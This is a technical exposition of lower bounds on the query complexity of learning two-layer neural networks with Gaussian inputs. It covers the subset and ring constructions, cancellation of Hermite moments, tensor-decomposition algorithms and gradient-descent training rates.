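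The ReLU's odd coefficients vanish above degree 1, so $s$ must be even. A direct calculation confirms this. When $s$ is odd, opposite patterns have opposite output weights, and each pair of neurons contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=u$, up to sign. The network is then linear, and for $s\ge3$ the linear terms add up to zero. For the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-u})$, the even coefficients vanish above degree 0, so $s$ must be odd. A polynomial activation of degree below $s$ always gives the zero function.

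### How large the functions are

The squared norm also follows from the moments. Let $N_t$ be the number of lists of length $t$ in which every coordinate of $S$ appears an odd number of times and no other coordinate appears. Then

$$\|f_S\|^2=4^s\sum_{t\ge s}\frac{c_t^2}{s^t}\,N_t\;\ge\;4^s\,c_s^2\,\frac{s!}{s^s}.$$

The inequality keeps only the term $t=s$, where the lists are the $s!$ orderings of $S$. By Stirling's formula $s!/s^s$ is about $e^{-s}$, up to a factor of order $\sqrt s$, and for the ReLU $c_s^2$ shrinks only like $s^{-5/2}$. Goel and colleagues conclude that for even $s$

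$$\|f_S\|=\Omega\!\left(\left(\tfrac4e\right)^{(1/2+o(1))\,s}\right),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that tends to zero as $s$ grows. The norm therefore grows at least about as fast as $1.21^s$. They prove the same rate for the sigmoid, though only for an infinite sequence of odd values of $s$, because they could not establish that every odd Hermite coefficient is nonzero.

The total output weight also grows, as $2^s$. Under the convention $\sum_i|a_i|\le1$, every output weight must be divided by $2^s$, and the lower bound on the norm becomes roughly $e^{-s/2}$, or $k^{-0.72}$. The zero function has error equal to the norm, so the family is hard only for learners that must be more accurate than that. The required accuracy is polynomial in $1/k$, and an efficient learner may take time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, so a superpolynomial lower bound at this accuracy still rules out an efficient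 learner.

The case $s=10$ with ReLU neurons illustrates the cancellation. The average of $|u\cdot x||v\cdot x|$ over Gaussian inputs has a closed form, and summing it over all pairs of sign patterns gives $\|f_S\|^2\approx2.12$. Each of the 1,024 neurons has mean square 0.5, so the network would have mean square 512 if their outputs were uncorrelated. The lower bound above is loose here because the degree-10 term contributes about 0.18, less than a tenth of the true value, and the rest comes from higher degrees.

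A much weaker bound on the norm would still give a superpolynomial result. For example, if we knew only that the norm exceeds $\exp(-\exp(s))$, we could take $s$ near $\log\log d$. The norm would then be at least an inverse polynomial in $d$, and the family would still have about $d^{\log\log d}$ members.

### The query bound

Dividing each function by its norm gives $M=\binom ds$ orthonormal functions. By the counting lemma, a correlational learner therefore needs more than $(M-2)\tau^2$ queries to reach an error below $1/\sqrt2$.

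Take $d=1000$ and $s=10$. The rescaled networks have 1,024 neurons with output weights of about $\pm0.69$, and there are

$$\binom{1000}{10}\approx2.6\times10^{23}$$

of them. At tolerance 0.001, the learner still needs about $2.6\times10^{17}$ queries.

For the general statement, use $\binom ds\ge(d/s)^s$. If $s\le\sqrt d$, then $M\ge d^{s/2}$, so a learner either uses a tolerance below $d^{-s/8}$ or makes at least about $d^{s/4}$ queries. Since $s=\log_2k$, this is the theorem of Goel and colleagues: learning two-layer networks with $k$ neurons over Gaussian inputs requires

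$$d^{\,\Omega(\log k)}\ \text{correlational queries}\quad\text{or tolerance}\quad d^{-\Omega(\log k)}.$$

The bound is only polynomial in $d$ when the number of neurons is constant, but if that number grows as a power of $d$, then $s$ is proportional to $\log d$ and the bound becomes $d^{\Omega(\log d)}$, which exceeds every polynomial. This bound applies to gradient descent on the squared loss regardless of the model being trained, as explained in the previous section. The paper also reports training experiments and gives a version of the theorem for random binary labels that covers all statistical queries.

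For this family, the exponent cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. A learner can go through all subsets $T$ of size $s$ and query the average of $y\prod_{i\in T}x_i$. By the flip argument, this average is zero for every subset except the right one, where it is the square root of the degree-$s$ term in the norm formula. For $s=10$, that is about 0.29 once the function is rescaled to norm 1. The search takes at most $\binom ds$ queries, or $d^{O(\log k)}$. A bound with a higher power of $d$ needs a different family, such as the ring family in the next section.

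### Earlier lower bounds and their restrictions

Two earlier results suggested that networks with Gaussian inputs could be hard to learn, and both used periodic functions. In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) considered targets of the form $\phi\big(\sum_{i\in S}x_i\big)$, where $S$ contains half of the coordinates and $\phi$ is a nearly periodic wave. They built $\phi$ from steep neurons. With ReLUs of slope $\kappa$, four neurons and a constant make a tent of height 1 and width $2/\kappa$, and evenly spaced tents make the wave. All the neurons therefore take the same sum as input and differ only in orientation and bias, whereas the subset family needs no biases.

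Two such targets are nearly uncorrelated when their subsets $S$ and $T$ each contain many coordinates missing from the other. If we fix the sum of the coordinates they share, the two labels become independent. The rest of each sum still varies over a range of order $\sqrt d$, which covers many periods of the wave, so the average label hardly depends on the shared part. The remaining correlation is at most of order $1/(\kappa^2d)$. There are exponentially many subsets with sufficiently small overlaps, and Song and colleagues obtain a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(d)}/(\lambda\kappa^2)$ queries for doing noticeably better than a constant prediction. The bound covers queries that use the label nonlinearly and holds for every log-concave distribution with independent coordinates, including the Gaussian.

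The parameter $\lambda$ limits how fast a query may change with the label. This Lipschitz condition is mild, since gradients of the usual losses satisfy it, and it is unnecessary if the labels have finite precision. The limit on the tolerance matters more. Because the correlations are small but not zero, the argument works only for tolerances above roughly $1/(\kappa\sqrt d)$, and thus for batches of up to about $\kappa^2d$ examples. Smaller tolerances require a larger slope $\kappa$ and therefore more neurons, since the network has about $\kappa\sqrt d$ of them up to a logarithmic factor. For $d=1000$ and tolerance $10^{-6}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the slope would need to be about 30,000 and the network would need about a million neurons. At the same tolerance, learning the subset family with 1,024 neurons still requires about $2.6\times10^{11}$ correlational queries.

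Song and colleagues also tested their targets by training networks with one, two or four hidden layers on 50,000 examples in 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. They used stochastic gradient descent with several learning rates and batch sizes. Once $\kappa\sqrt d$ exceeded about 5, none of these networks did better than a constant prediction.

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, studied targets $\psi(w\cdot x)$ with a periodic function $\psi$ and a long weight vector $w$ of unknown direction. The simplest case is $\cos(2\pi w\cdot x)$. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

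$$\mathbf{E}[\cos(2\pi u\cdot x)\cos(2\pi v\cdot x)]=\tfrac12\Big(e^{-2\pi^2\|u-v\|^2}+e^{-2\pi^2\|u+v\|^2}\Big).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal and have length 1, this is about $7\times10^{-18}$. If we fit the target with another cosine by minimizing the squared error, the loss has only three critical points: a maximum at zero and global minima at $w$ and $-w$. There are no bad local minima, but gradient descent still fails because the loss is almost perfectly flat except near those three points.

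Shamir proves this flatness for any differentiable model. When the direction of $w$ is random and the model's derivatives are bounded, the variance of the gradient at any fixed parameter setting is at most of order $\exp(-\Omega(\min(d,\|w\|^2)))$. If the gradients are slightly inaccurate, training for fewer than exponentially many steps almost always produces a model that does not depend on $w$. The theorem covers only gradient methods, and Shamir left the extension to statistical queries open. Its target functions are also not exactly small networks, because a finite ReLU network can match a periodic function only over a bounded range of inputs.

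The same paper contains a hardness result for fixed ReLU networks with a clipped output, but the input distribution depends on the network. This result also relies on an assumption about random logical formulas and applies only to algorithms unaffected by invertible linear changes of the input. Goel and colleagues used a standard Gaussian input and targets that are exactly small two-layer networks, and their bound holds at every inverse-polynomial tolerance.

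## The second hard family: a ring of neurons in a hidden plane

The subset family needs 1,024 neurons to cancel every Hermite moment of degree below 10. In their 2020 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues cancel the same moments with 20 neurons. They space the neurons evenly around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, alternate the signs of the output weights, and hide the plane in $d$ dimensions. The degree of the first nonzero moment grows linearly with the number of neurons $k$ instead of logarithmically, which raises the lower bound from $d^{\Omega(\log k)}$ to $d^{\Omega(k)}$.

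### The construction

Let $p$ and $q$ be coordinates in a plane. For a whole number $r\ge2$, the ring is the function

$$F(p,q)=\sum_{m=1}^{2r}(-1)^m\,\varphi\!\left(p\cos\frac{\pi m}{r}+q\sin\frac{\pi m}{r}\right).$$

It has $k=2r$ neurons. Neighbouring weight vectors are separated by an angle of $\pi/r$ and have opposite output weights, $+1$ and $-1$.

To place the ring in $d$ dimensions, take a $2\times d$ matrix $W$ whose rows are orthogonal unit vectors, and let $f_W(x)=F(Wx)$. The rows of $W$ span the hidden plane, and the two entries of $Wx$ are the coordinates of the input's projection onto it. For Gaussian inputs these entries are independent standard Gaussians, so $f_W$ has the same norm for every $W$. The learner is given $r$ and $\varphi$ and has to find the plane.

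With ReLU neurons and $r=2$, the four weight vectors point along the positive and negative axes, and opposite neurons combine into absolute values:

$$F(p,q)=|p|-|q|.$$

This is the subset family's two-coordinate network, rotated. That network computes $(|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|)/\sqrt2$, which equals $|p|-|q|$ for $p=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $q=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. This change of coordinates combines a 45-degree rotation with a reflection that does not affect the function. The subset family uses only planes spanned by two coordinate axes, while the ring family allows any plane. For larger $k$, the subset family's neurons span $\log_2k$ dimensions, while the ring's still span only two.

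### Why the low moments vanish

Describe a point of the plane by its distance $R$ from the origin and its angle $\theta$. Neuron $m$ then receives the input $R\cos(\theta-\pi m/r)$. If we increase $\theta$ by $\pi/r$, each neuron receives what its neighbour received before, and the neighbour's output weight has the opposite sign. Therefore

$$F(R,\theta+\pi/r)=-F(R,\theta).$$

At a fixed distance $R$, we can write $F$ as a sum of waves $\cos n\theta$ and $\sin n\theta$. Shifting $\theta$ by $\pi/r$ multiplies the complex wave $e^{in\theta}$ by $e^{in\pi/r}$. This factor must equal $-1$ for every wave that appears in $F$, which happens only if $n$ is an odd multiple of $r$. The ring therefore contains only the angular frequencies $r, 3r, 5r$ and so on.

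A polynomial of degree $t$ in $p$ and $q$ contains only angular frequencies up to $t$. If $t<r$, it shares no frequency with $F$, so its correlation with $F$ is zero. The same is true of a polynomial in all $d$ coordinates, because averaging over the directions perpendicular to the plane leaves a polynomial in $p$ and $q$ of no higher degree. Therefore all Hermite moments of $f_W$ of degree below $r$, including the mean, are zero.

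Diakonikolas and colleagues state this result in two ways. Their introduction has the first $r-1$ moments vanish, but a later lemma claims zero correlation with every polynomial of degree at most $r$. The case $r=2$ decides between them:

$$\mathbf{E}\big[(|p|-|q|)(p^2-q^2)\big]=2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx1.60.$$

So the introduction is right. The proof of the lemma wrongly excludes the frequency $r$, which already occurs in a polynomial of degree $r$, the real part of $(p+iq)^r$. This error does not affect the theorem, because the final bound uses only the smaller number of vanishing moments.

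The argument doesn't depend on the activation, and it still holds if we apply an odd function such as tanh or sign to the network's output. But it doesn't guarantee that $F$ is nonzero. For ReLU neurons, $r$ must be even, for the same reason that $s$ must be even in the subset family. If $r$ is odd, opposite neurons have opposite output weights, so the network is linear. Its degree-1 moment vanishes, so it must be zero.

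For a general activation $\varphi$ and even $r$, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that $F$ is identically zero exactly when the even part of $\varphi$ is a polynomial of degree below $r$. For odd $r$, the same condition applies to the odd part of $\varphi$. Sigmoid neurons therefore give a nonzero $F$ for every odd $r$.

### The size of the function

So much cancellation might make $F$ too small to matter. For ReLU neurons, we can compute its size exactly. Each ReLU switches on or off across the line perpendicular to its weight vector, and for even $r$ this line passes through two other weight vectors of the ring. So $F$ is linear in each of the $2r$ sectors between neighbouring neurons. Reflecting the plane across the bisector of a sector swaps neurons with opposite output weights, so $F$ changes sign under the reflection and must be zero on the bisector.

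The bisectors form $r$ lines through the origin. Adding up the neurons' outputs shows that $|F|$ at any point is the distance to the nearest of these lines, divided by $\cos(\pi/2r)$. The graph of $F$ looks like a pleated sheet, with $r$ ridges and $r$ valleys running outward from the origin. Averaging the squared distance over a Gaussian input gives

$$\|F\|^2=\frac{1-\frac r\pi\sin\frac\pi r}{\cos^2\frac{\pi}{2r}}\approx\frac{\pi^2}{6r^2}.$$

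The norm is therefore about $1.28/r$ for large $r$, and the lowest angular frequency alone accounts for about $4/(\pi r)$, or $1.27/r$. For $r=10$ the norm is 0.130, whereas it would be about 3.2 if the outputs of the 20 neurons were uncorrelated. Despite this substantial cancellation, the norm falls only in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. Rescaling the output weights to about $\pm0.78\,r$ makes the norm 1.

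Under the convention $\sum_i|a_i|\le1$, each output weight is at most $1/(2r)$ in size and the norm becomes about $0.64/r^2$, or $2.6/k^2$. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) uses the ring with this scaling and states a lower bound of order $1/r$ on its norm. The exact formula shows that this bound is too large. The paper's estimate ignores the cancellation from Hermite degrees of about $100r$ upward, but the cancellation remains strong up to degrees of about $r^2$. The correction changes the paper's later results only by polynomial factors.

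The scaling affects what "hard to learn" means. With total output weight 1, a learner allowed an error above $2.6/k^2$ can return zero. More generally, Goel, Gollakota and Klivans calculate that a polynomial of degree $O(\epsilon^{-4/3})$ approximates a ReLU to error $\epsilon$. The same holds for a network with total output weight 1, so fitting a polynomial takes about $d^{O(\epsilon^{-4/3})}$ time for any number of neurons. At constant accuracy this is polynomial in $d$, so under this convention a growing lower bound requires a shrinking $\epsilon$. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead scale the functions to norm 1 and prove hardness for a small constant error. The total output weight is then about $0.4\,k^2$, still polynomial in $k$.

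### Correlation between two planes

The ring construction adapts a technique from Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016). Their paper, *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, used it to study learning a probability distribution from unlabelled samples. They took a one-dimensional distribution whose first several moments match those of a Gaussian, hid it along an unknown direction, and made all perpendicular directions Gaussian. Two such distributions with different hidden directions $v$ and $v'$ are almost uncorrelated, because their correlation falls as a power of $|v\cdot v'|$ whose exponent grows with the number of matching moments. The ring construction hides a function in an unknown plane instead of a distribution along an unknown direction.

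Take two planes with matrices $U$ and $V$. Let $\eta$ be the largest inner product between a unit vector in one plane and a unit vector in the other. It is 0 if the planes are orthogonal and 1 if they share a line. Let $T_t$ be the degree-$t$ moment of $F$, a tensor with $2^t$ entries. The matrices carry this tensor into $d$-dimensional space, and by the orthogonality of Hermite polynomials

$$\mathbf{E}[f_U(x)f_V(x)]=\sum_{t\ge r}\big\langle T_t,\,(UV^{\top})^{\otimes t}\,T_t\big\rangle .$$

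The sum starts at $t=r$ because the lower moments vanish. The matrix $UV^{\top}$ acts once on each of the tensor's $t$ indices and stretches no vector by more than $\eta$. Hence

$$\big|\mathbf{E}[f_U(x)f_V(x)]\big|\le\sum_{t\ge r}\eta^t\,\|T_t\|^2\le\eta^r\,\|F\|^2.$$

For $r=10$, if every direction in one plane is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, then $\eta\le0.5$ and the correlation is at most a thousandth of the squared norm. Two random planes in 1,000 dimensions typically have $\eta$ near 0.06, which puts the correlation below $10^{-12}$ of the squared norm. A learner that queries the ring function of a guessed plane therefore gets almost no signal unless the guess is already good.

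### Exponentially many nearly orthogonal planes

High-dimensional space has room for a huge number of planes that are pairwise almost orthogonal. The four entries of $UV^{\top}$ are inner products of unit vectors. For independent random planes, each entry exceeds $a$ in absolute value with probability at most $2e^{-da^2/2}$. Since $\eta$ is at most twice the largest entry, it exceeds a given value $\eta_0$ with probability at most $8e^{-d\eta_0^2/8}$. Adding up these probabilities over all pairs shows that one can choose about

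$$M=\tfrac12\,e^{d\eta_0^2/16}$$

planes such that $\eta\le\eta_0$ for every pair. With $\eta_0=d^{-1/4}$, this gives $\tfrac12e^{\sqrt d/16}$ planes.

Diakonikolas and colleagues take the two rows of each matrix from a large set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors, but the correlation bound assumes exactly orthogonal rows. Using random planes avoids this problem. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians* (2024) also states the required fact, that there are $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ matrices with exactly orthonormal rows such that, for any two of them $U$ and $V$, the entries of $UV^{\top}$ are of order $d^{-1/10}$ or smaller.

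### The query bound

Now scale all the functions to norm 1. With $\eta_0=d^{-1/4}$, their pairwise correlations are at most $\gamma=d^{-r/4}$. By the counting argument for small correlations, a learner needs more than $M(\tau^2-\gamma)$ correlational queries if $\tau^2>\gamma$. So it must either use a tolerance below $\sqrt2\,d^{-r/8}$ or make more than

$$\tfrac12\,e^{\sqrt d/16}\,d^{-r/4}$$

queries. Because $r=k/2$, this is the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues: any correlational learner requires

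$$\text{tolerance }d^{-\Omega(k)}\quad\text{or}\quad 2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}\text{ queries}.$$

The exponential factor dominates as long as $k\log d$ is small compared with $\sqrt d$. For larger $k$, the bound stops growing with $k$ but remains exponential in a power of $d$, because a large network can contain a smaller ring while its other neurons have output weight zero.

The choice $\eta_0=d^{-1/4}$ makes the proof short but gives nothing at moderate dimension. For $d=1000$ it yields fewer than four planes. Averaging over all planes at once gives a much better number. We start with one ring and rotate the whole $d$-dimensional space at random. Turning the hidden plane by $\pi/r$ leaves the length of $x$ unchanged, so $f_W$ is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below $r$, even after multiplication by a function of $|x|$. The expansion of $f_W$ in spherical harmonics, the higher-dimensional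 counterpart of the waves $\cos n\theta$ and $\sin n\theta$, therefore begins at degree $r$. A random rotation favors no harmonic over another of the same degree. For any fixed query of norm 1, the squared answer thus averages to at most $1/D$, where

$$D=\binom{d+r-1}{r}-\binom{d+r-3}{r-2}\approx\frac{d^r}{r!}$$

is the number of independent harmonics of degree $r$ (the approximation holds when $d$ is much larger than $r^2$). At tolerance $\tau$, a zero answer rules out at most a fraction $1/(D\tau^2)$ of all planes.

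For $d=1000$ and $r=10$, $D$ is about $2.9\times10^{23}$. At tolerance 0.001, a learner needs about $10^{17}$ queries to have a one in three chance that at least one of them rules out zero as an answer. The subset family gives a bound of about the same size but uses 1,024 neurons, compared with 20 for the ring.

### Comparison with the subset family

Each bound depends on the lowest degree at which the moments do not vanish. That degree is $\log_2k$ for the subset family and $k/2$ for the ring.

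| Neurons $k$ | First nonzero moment, subset family | First nonzero moment, ring family |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 64 | 6 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 512 |

Both bounds exceed every fixed polynomial in $d$ once $k$ grows with $d$, but they grow at very different rates. If $k$ is a small power of $d$, the subset family gives $d^{\Omega(\log d)}$, while the ring gives a bound exponential in a power of $d$. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the ring gives the stronger result. But the proof for the ring needs the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian and leaves small correlations, unlike the sign-flip argument for their own family.

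The stronger bound also shows more precisely at what network size mixed signs make learning harder. If $k$ grows like $\sqrt{\log d}$, up to lower-order factors, the ring rules out polynomial-time correlational learning, but the same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of that size with positive output weights.

Diakonikolas and Kane point out that, because of the ring, algorithms that estimate moments to find the subspace containing the weight vectors must go up to a degree proportional to $k$, and that writing down a moment tensor of that degree takes $d^{\Omega(k)}$ time. For $d=1000$ and $r=10$, the lowest-degree moment that contains any information about the plane has about $2.9\times10^{23}$ distinct entries. In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion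 for every strategy based purely on such moments, and use it to motivate tests that condition on the value of the label. Those tests are not correlational queries, so the ring bound does not apply to them.

### Nearly orthogonal planes, crowded neurons

The proof relies on planes that are nearly orthogonal to one another, but the neurons within each network are not. Weight vectors from two different networks in the family have an inner product of at most $\eta_0$. Within one network with $r=10$, neighbouring weight vectors are 18 degrees apart and have inner product 0.951. Every neuron also has an exact opposite, so the coherence is 1. Merging each opposite pair into a single absolute value still leaves ten directions in a plane, so any three of them are linearly dependent.

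This crowding is what makes the moments cancel. By the moment identity, the squared size of the degree-$t$ moment is

$$c_t^2\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^t.$$

The $2r$ terms with $i=j$ each contribute $+1$, so the other terms must add up to $-2r$ for the total to be zero. In the ring, the negative terms come from neurons with opposite output weights. The largest come from neighbours, whose inner products are close enough to 1 to remain large when raised to the power $t$. For $r=10$ and $t=8$, a neighbouring pair contributes $-0.67$.

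## Why near-orthogonal weight vectors remove the obstruction

If all the weight vectors of a network are far apart, the negative terms are too small for the kind of cancellation that occurs in the ring. Suppose every output weight is $1$ or $-1$. The terms with $i=j$ add up to $k$, and each of the other $k(k-1)$ terms is at least $-\rho^t$. Therefore

$$\Big\|\sum_i a_iw_i^{\otimes t}\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^t\ \ge\ k\big(1-(k-1)\rho^t\big).$$

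If the output weights differ in size, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound with $\sum_i a_i^2$ in place of the first $k$. The power $\rho^t$ shrinks as the degree grows, and once

$$t\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2k)}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

the squared size is at least $k/2$. No choice of signs can then make the Hermite moment $M_t$ vanish, provided the activation's coefficient $c_t$ is not zero. For ReLU neurons we take the next even degree.

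A moment $M_t$ that does not cancel makes weak learning possible. A learner can estimate the $d^t$ entries of $M_t$ with correlational queries and add the polynomial $\langle M_t,H_t(x)\rangle$ to the best constant prediction. This lowers the squared error by $\|M_t\|^2$, which is at least $c_t^2k/2$. If $t$ stays bounded as $d$ grows, this takes polynomial time, so cancellation cannot produce a superpolynomial lower bound for weak learning.

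### From orthogonal neurons to the ring

For orthogonal neurons, $\rho=0$ and the squared size is exactly $k$ at every degree from 1 upward. Nothing cancels.

Let $\rho=d^{-c}$ and $k=d^b$ for constants $b$ and $c$. The threshold is about $b/c$, which does not grow with $d$, so even a polynomial number of neurons can cancel only a bounded number of moments. For 1,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest of the half million inner products is about 0.15, and the bound at degree 4 guarantees a squared size of at least roughly $k/2$. The true value is typically within one percent of $k$, because most of the inner products are far smaller than the largest.

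For the ring, the bound gives nothing until we merge each opposite pair of neurons into an absolute value. The remaining $r$ directions have $\rho=\cos(\pi/r)$. Since $\log(1/\rho)$ is about $\pi^2/(2r^2)$, the threshold is now

$$\frac{\log(2r)}{\log(1/\cos(\pi/r))}\approx\frac{2}{\pi^2}\,r^2\log(2r).$$

For $r=10$ this is about 60, although the ring's degree-10 moment is already nonzero. The bound is loose here because it treats every pair of neurons as being as close as the closest pair.

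A different argument gives the exact limit for absolute-value neurons. Let $w_1,\dots,w_r$ lie on different lines and fix one index $i$. For every other index $j$, choose a vector $v_j$ that is perpendicular to $w_j$ but not to $w_i$. The product $\prod_{j\ne i}(v_j\cdot w)$ is zero at every weight vector except $w_i$, and it is a linear function of $w^{\otimes(r-1)}$. If $\sum_j a_jw_j^{\otimes(r-1)}$ were zero, applying this function to it would give $a_i=0$. Adding factors to the product extends the argument to all higher degrees. So $r$ absolute-value neurons can cancel moments only up to degree $r-1$, and the ring cancels all of them. Unlike the coherence bound, this argument does not control the size of the surviving moment, which can be tiny if two lines nearly coincide.

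### Recovering the neurons from a moment

Weak learning needs only a nonzero moment, while the classical algorithms for accurate learning recover the individual neurons. The degree-2 moment is not enough to recover them, because networks with different weight vectors can have the same degree-2 moment, as in the earlier example of two neurons in a plane. Higher-degree tensors do not have this ambiguity.

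For ReLU neurons without biases, a learner can use the degree-4 moment $T=\sum_i b_iw_i^{\otimes4}$, where $b_i=c_4a_i$. It draws a random vector $u$ and contracts two of the tensor's four indices with $u$, which leaves the matrix

$$A_u=\sum_i b_i\,(w_i\cdot u)^2\,w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

It does the same with a second random vector $v$. Let $A_v^{+}$ be the matrix that inverts $A_v$ on the span of the weight vectors and is zero perpendicular to it. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, then

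$$A_uA_v^{+}\,w_i=\frac{(w_i\cdot u)^2}{(w_i\cdot v)^2}\,w_i .$$

Every weight vector is therefore an eigenvector of $A_uA_v^{+}$. The eigenvalues are distinct with probability 1, so a standard eigenvector computation finds each neuron. The $b_i$ cancel, so mixed signs cause no problem here.

Once the directions are known, $T=\sum_i b_iw_i^{\otimes4}$ is a system of linear equations for the $b_i$, which give the output weights $a_i$. The fourth power is the same for $w_i$ and $-w_i$, so the signs must come from the degree-1 moment $\tfrac12\sum_i a_iw_i$. Because the $w_i$ are linearly independent, only one choice of signs produces this moment.

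Errors in the tensor entries can grow in the eigenvector step because $A_v^{+}$ divides by the eigenvalues of $A_v$, some of which may be small. The condition number of the matrix $W$ with columns $w_1,\dots,w_k$ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, which are the largest and smallest factors by which $W$ stretches a vector. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, call the eigenvector step Jennrich's algorithm and state that it succeeds if the error in each tensor entry is below an inverse polynomial in the condition number, the dimension and the inverse of the target accuracy. Polynomially many examples are enough to achieve this when the condition number is polynomial.

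Near-orthogonality guarantees a small condition number. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ has ones on its diagonal and entries of size at most $\rho$ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues lie within $(k-1)\rho$ of 1. If $(k-1)\rho\le\tfrac12$, the condition number of $W$ is at most $\sqrt3$. The converse fails. Two neighbours from the ring with $r=10$ are nearly parallel, but the condition number of that pair is only 6.3. The algorithm fails on the whole ring because its weight vectors are linearly dependent, which makes the smallest singular value zero.

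### Guarantees under full rank

The algorithms of 2017 to 2021 assume that $W$ has full rank, meaning that its columns are linearly independent. Ge and colleagues also needed positive output weights. They avoided an explicit tensor decomposition by changing the training objective, first by replacing the student's activation with its degree-2 and degree-4 Hermite terms. Stochastic gradient descent then found the true weights in simulations, but they had no proof that it always would.

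They could prove that every local minimum of a second objective is close to the true set of weight vectors, up to order and sign. For orthogonal neurons, this objective penalizes two student vectors for overlapping with the same target neuron and rewards a student vector for aligning with a single one. The objective is an average of $y$ times a function of $x$, plus a penalty on the lengths of the student vectors, so computing its gradients requires only correlational queries, as does moment estimation. The lower bounds for the two hard families therefore apply to all these algorithms, but the full-rank assumption excludes those families.

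According to Awasthi and colleagues, *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* also assumes full rank and allows several outputs but no biases. Their own algorithm also handles biases. A neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$ contributes to the degree-4 moment in proportion to $b^2-1$, so a neuron with $b=\pm1$ disappears from that tensor. The algorithm decomposes the degree-3 and degree-4 moments together because consecutive Hermite polynomials have no common root. A neuron with a large positive bias is almost linear on typical inputs, and several such neurons cannot be told apart, so the algorithm fits their sum with a linear function and still predicts accurately.

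Awasthi and colleagues also allow more neurons than dimensions. For a constant $\ell$, they need only the tensors $w_i^{\otimes\ell}$ to be linearly independent, and they decompose the moments of degree $2\ell+1$ and $2\ell+2$. The complexity grows exponentially with $\ell$. For the merged ring, these tensors become independent only at $\ell=r-1$, so the method would need moments of degree about $2r$, with at least $d^{2r-1}$ entries. This agrees with the $d^{\Omega(k)}$ lower bound.

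### When the activation hides a single neuron

A moment can also vanish because $c_t=0$, and no condition on the weight vectors prevents that. The information exponent $p$ of an activation is the lowest degree $t\ge1$ with $c_t\ne0$. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for the absolute value and $k$ for the Hermite polynomial $h_k$.

Let the network be a single neuron $h_p(w\cdot x)$ with unknown $w$. The neurons with weights $w$ and $v$ have correlation $(w\cdot v)^p$. One can choose superpolynomially many directions whose pairwise inner products are at most about $d^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so their correlations are at most about $d^{-p/2}$. By the counting argument for small correlations, a correlational learner with polynomially many queries then needs a tolerance of about $d^{-p/4}$, which corresponds to about $d^{p/2}$ examples per query. For $d=1000$ and $p=10$ this is $10^{15}$ examples.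 If $p$ grows with $d$, the bound is superpolynomial even for a single neuron.

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) gives the matching training rates. Online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a fresh example at each step, needs about $d^{p-1}$ examples for $p\ge2$, and a version that smooths the loss achieves the optimal $d^{p/2}$. Both rates apply to learners that use the label only linearly.

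The rate $d^{p-1}$ arises because the student's weight vector aligns slowly with the target's at first. Let $m$ be the overlap between the two vectors. With a random start, $m$ is initially about $d^{-1/2}$, and the average gradient increases it at a rate proportional to $m^{p-1}$. For $p>2$, the solution of $dm/dt=m^{p-1}$ stays near its starting value until time about $d^{(p-2)/2}$ and then rises abruptly. The noise in single examples limits the step size to about $d^{-p/2}$, and dividing the time by the step size gives $d^{p-1}$ steps.

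### Gradient training with near-orthogonal neurons

With several target neurons, the same slow growth makes student neurons specialize. For $p>2$, a larger overlap grows disproportionately faster, so each student neuron ends up aligned with the target neuron it overlapped most at the start. Near-orthogonality limits interference between the overlaps, because movement toward $w_i$ changes the overlap with $w_j$ by at most $\rho$ times as much as the overlap with $w_i$.

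*Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a proof for sums of $k$ unknown polynomials, each applied along its own direction. They train the first layer on the correlation loss $-y\,h_\theta(x)$, which removes the interaction between student neurons, and then fit the output weights by convex optimization. About $kd^{p-1}$ examples suffice. Correlational learners need about $kd^{p/2}$ examples to learn $k$ near-orthogonal neurons, roughly as many as they need to learn $k$ neurons separately. The printed assumption requires either $\rho\lesssim1/k$ or $k\lesssim\sqrt d$, up to logarithms, but a lemma in the proof uses both.

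Training can take far fewer examples if the activation has a degree-2 term as well as higher ones. Ren and Lee (2024), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, study orthonormal neurons whose activation has a degree-2 term and then nothing until degree $L$. The absolute value minus its mean has this form, with $L=4$. The degree-2 term draws student neurons into the span of the target neurons without favoring any direction within it. Once there, a student neuron has an overlap of about $k^{-1/2}$ with each target instead of $d^{-1/2}$, and the degree-$L$ term only has to separate $k$ directions in a $k$-dimensional space. Training then takes about $dk^{L-1}$ examples, compared with about $kd^{L-1}$ without the degree-2 term. For $d=1000$, $k=20$ and $L=4$, this is 8 million instead of 20 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

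Both proofs use the correlation loss, which works badly when the output weights differ greatly in size. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* instead trains both layers together on the squared loss. Once the student has learned a strong neuron, that neuron no longer contributes to the error or masks the weaker ones. The student learns each neuron abruptly, after a time inversely proportional to the neuron's output weight. If the output weights follow a power law, the many abrupt drops in error add up to a smooth power-law decline.

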